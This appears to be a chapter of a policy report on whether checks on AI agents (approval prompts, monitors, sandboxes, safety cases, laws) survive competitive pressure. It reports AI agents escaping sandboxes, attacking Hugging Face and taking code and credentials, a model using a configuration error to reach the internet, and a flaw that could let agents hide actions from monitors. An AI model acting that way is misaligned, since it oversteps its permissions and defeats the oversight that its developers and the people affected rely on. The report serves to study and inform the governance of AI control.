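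The evaluators would also record how long staff took to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. They would treat an agent that left its sandbox but lost its connection within a minute very differently from one that stayed connected for 12 days.

Evaluators would need many runs. If they saw no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and at a 0.3 percent failure rate, 10,000 agents would produce about 30 failures. If agents can share what they find, one failure may be enough for others to get past the check too.

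Outside researchers are gaining some of the access they need to test these checks. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of AI incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that will let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations study its experimental models and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. A fair test would require the evaluators to choose the models and arrangements themselves.

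## Will the checks be kept when they slow work down?

People can remove a check that works well because it slows them down. A user can switch off approval prompts in seconds, and a manager can raise a spending limit by changing one number. OpenAI had turned off several of its safeguards for a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In everyday work, people loosen checks to save time, and Anthropic has published figures on how often they do it.

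### A million tool calls

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Claude read each call in context and judged how risky it was, how independently the agent was working, and what safeguards were visible. Anthropic also studied Claude Code sessions, which it can follow from start to finish.

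About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

In a sample of this size, that means about 200,000 calls had no visible safeguard and about 8,000 were irreversible actions. Anthropic does not report how many calls belong to both groups, although that number would be the most useful for judging the danger. If irreversible actions had safeguards at the same rate as other calls, about 1,600 of them would have had no visible safeguard, but deployers may well guard such actions more carefully.

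The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, it found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it recorded no involvement. However, Anthropic cannot see everything its customers have built, so a reviewer may have later checked some calls that looked unsupervised.

People were less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67 percent on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users, who allow agents more freedom.

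More experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions do this in roughly 20 percent of them, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. Growing trust may not explain the whole increase, because people who dislike giving an agent that much freedom may stop using it before their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's data on why people interrupt give only limited support to the idea that they are watching for danger. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the next, at 17 percent, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions therefore seem intended to get the work done well.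 The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns alone.

These data cover one company's customers between late 2025 and early 2026. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, and Anthropic could not separate real work from tests. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test code before releasing it, and only a few percent were for finance. A company that runs an invoice agent cannot test a payment in the same way, so its staff may be slower to give up approvals, or may give them up with less protection.

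### Sessions that start with the prompts off

By the summer, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post announcing its change of default. This figure cannot be compared with the February ones to show a trend, because it measures the mode in which a session starts and does not separate new users from experienced ones.

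The new default, auto mode, does not override a choice the user has already made. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps the following week. The change replaces a person's check with a program's for users who used to read each prompt, and adds a check for those who used to bypass the prompts and now accept the new default.

Anthropic also reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). The company does not say how it made the comparison. The most productive teams may have been the first to adopt the feature, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. But even a gain of 5 percent would give a manager a reason to drop manual approval, and a classifier that rarely interrupts anyone is more likely to stay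 on.

### How competition could widen permissions

A company whose staff approve every action will finish less work than a rival that lets its agents act without approval, and may lose customers to it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts that people will take humans out of the loop as soon as the humans stop contributing. A developer may design its agents to keep people involved, but it will face pressure to compromise, and its users will try to undo the restrictions. This could happen even if developers had solved alignment, because giving AI systems more authority works better in each particular case. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about whole economies.

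A firm that removes its checks may not learn from experience that this was a mistake, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and a small firm's agent takes 50 actions a day. Without checks, the firm would go 200 working days, on average, before the first harmful action, and each month without one would make the decision look sensible.

A firm that counts only its own money will keep a check when

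cost of the check < probability of harm × size of the harm × share of the harm that the firm pays for

where the probability is that of a harmful action the check would have stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking a payment costs 2 euros in staff time and delay, and that the check stops one bad payment in 10,000, each of which would do 50,000 euros of damage. The check then prevents 5 euros of damage per payment and is worth having. But if the firm would pay for only a fifth of the damage, because most of it falls on suppliers or on people whose data leaks, the check saves the firm 1 euro and costs it 2. The firm will keep the check only if it expects to pay at least 40 percent of the damage.

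Competition makes checks more expensive, since a delay also loses business. Those who expect companies to keep the checks argue that the expected cost of harm rises too, because companies learn from incidents that harm is more likely than they thought, and lawsuits make them pay for more of it.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence for this reply is that two leading developers slowed down. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, and that many tasks had to wait until engineers moved them to safer environments. The new monitoring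 adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Unlike a pause, which is temporary, the monitoring requires this extra computing for as long as OpenAI keeps it on.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of agents attack its research systems, and some of the agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. It repaired the flaws, cut off internet access during training and resumed on 1 October.

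The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses in a separate pilot review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

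OpenAI has also accepted a product delay. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back to meet the company's safety standards, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which observed that neither company was stopping. At the end of November, around the time that OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI capability, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. Anthropic said that the delay was unrelated to any security incident. If so, it does not show that incidents push companies towards caution, but it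 does show that a company under competitive pressure can choose to slow down.

These decisions are evidence against the prediction that no developer will give up speed for safety. They are weaker evidence that caution will last, because both of OpenAI's pauses followed serious failures and the second lasted less than two weeks. The pauses also concerned OpenAI's own training and research, and a developer can pause that work without its customers restoring any approval prompts.

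Liability has had little time to influence developers. California sued OpenAI in November, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the pauses in August and September, although OpenAI's lawyers may have expected it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety. If a court agrees, developers will have a stronger financial reason to keep their checks. But the accusation also supports the view that competition will lead developers to drop them, since it describes a company that competition had already made careless.

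OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, states that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company does not know whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and that no one cross a threshold without demonstrating adequate safeguards. The test for the first threshold would be how well people can monitor the model.

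A shared standard would directly address the competition problem, because companies would no longer fall behind for being careful. But OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Its preferred measure of capability is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. The company's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. A company that suspected its rivals of cheating would therefore have no good way to check.

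### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal to make slowing down part of its routine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from industries where failures kill people and concern whether a system is fit to deploy. OpenAI's proposal would apply the idea before deployment, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

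The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how well the sandboxes contain the model, and how staff monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Automated graders would not see a model's chain of thought, which should avoid the problem that Korbak and colleagues described.

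The proposal also gives several people the power to stop a run. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an employee would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The leader of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, with consequences for their performance review. If a new flaw undermined the case, staff would follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

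Training would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time. This might have shortened the September run, which allegedly continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected a problem. It would not have stopped the run that triggered an alert in June, because staff responded and decided that the run could continue.

Everyone with a veto works for the company whose models the veto would delay. The dissenting report and the access promised to auditors would make it harder to ignore a weakness, but a company can withdraw a procedure it adopted voluntarily. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't limit what a finished model may do for a customer. OpenAI's November account describes separate safety reviews before a model is used internally and before it is released publicly, but the customer still decides whether the model may pay an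 invoice without approval.

### What the law requires

Laws could keep checks in place when competition would remove them, but most rules written for advanced AI don't cover the stage where these checks operate. They require developers to assess risks beforehand or to report harm afterwards.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on oversight in use. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override or disregard its output, and stop it. Approval before each action is a general requirement only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a provider could comply with a working stop button and staff trained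 to use it.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI has also postponed these duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The industry federation FEDIL lists human oversight, risk management and automatic logging among the postponed duties. Even after those dates, an agent that pays suppliers would probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act does not class paying invoices as a high-risk use.

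Model providers that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The code does not specify which of an agent's actions a customer should check.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. As passed in 2025, it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The theft of code and credentials from Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify under the first provision.

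Both the code and the Californian law cover some of a developer's internal use of its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with them, describes assessments of models the company has released and, in some cases, of models it uses internally that might circumvent oversight.

Singapore has gone furthest in describing checks on an agent's actions. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, advises organisations that deploy agents to limit the agents' autonomy and access to tools and data, and to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. For the invoice agent, a checkpoint could be any payment above 5,000 euros. But the framework is a guide to best practice, according to the law firm CMS's *Singapore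 Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, and companies are not required to follow it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has had some effect, since OpenAI says its agreements with four outside evaluators support its commitments under the accord. But those evaluators do not help decide whether a customer's agent may act.

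| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Legal force | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The ability to override and stop; a check before acting only for remote identification |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models | Voluntary, as a way to meet binding duties | Assessment, and a report after serious incidents |
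| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Binding | Assessment, and a report after the gravest incidents |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | None | Assessment, and checks on significant actions |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | None | Assessment by outsiders |

The binding rules that require a check before an action, such as those for stockbrokers, apply to whoever carries out the action, whether a person or an AI system requested it.

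OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability and promises support for state legislation until Congress acts. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require deployers and users, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. That requirement would cover the company that runs an invoice agent, but a duty to secure a system is much vaguer than a duty to check its payments.

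In its February study, Anthropic advises against laws that require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, but its testers' poor results in the approval experiment support it. A narrower law could require a check, by a person or a program, only for irreversible actions. If Anthropic's figure is roughly right, such a law would affect about 0.8 percent of tool calls, and a company would save little by evading it. Legislators would have to define "irreversible", because a deployer in a hurry would have a strong incentive to classify its own actions as reversible.
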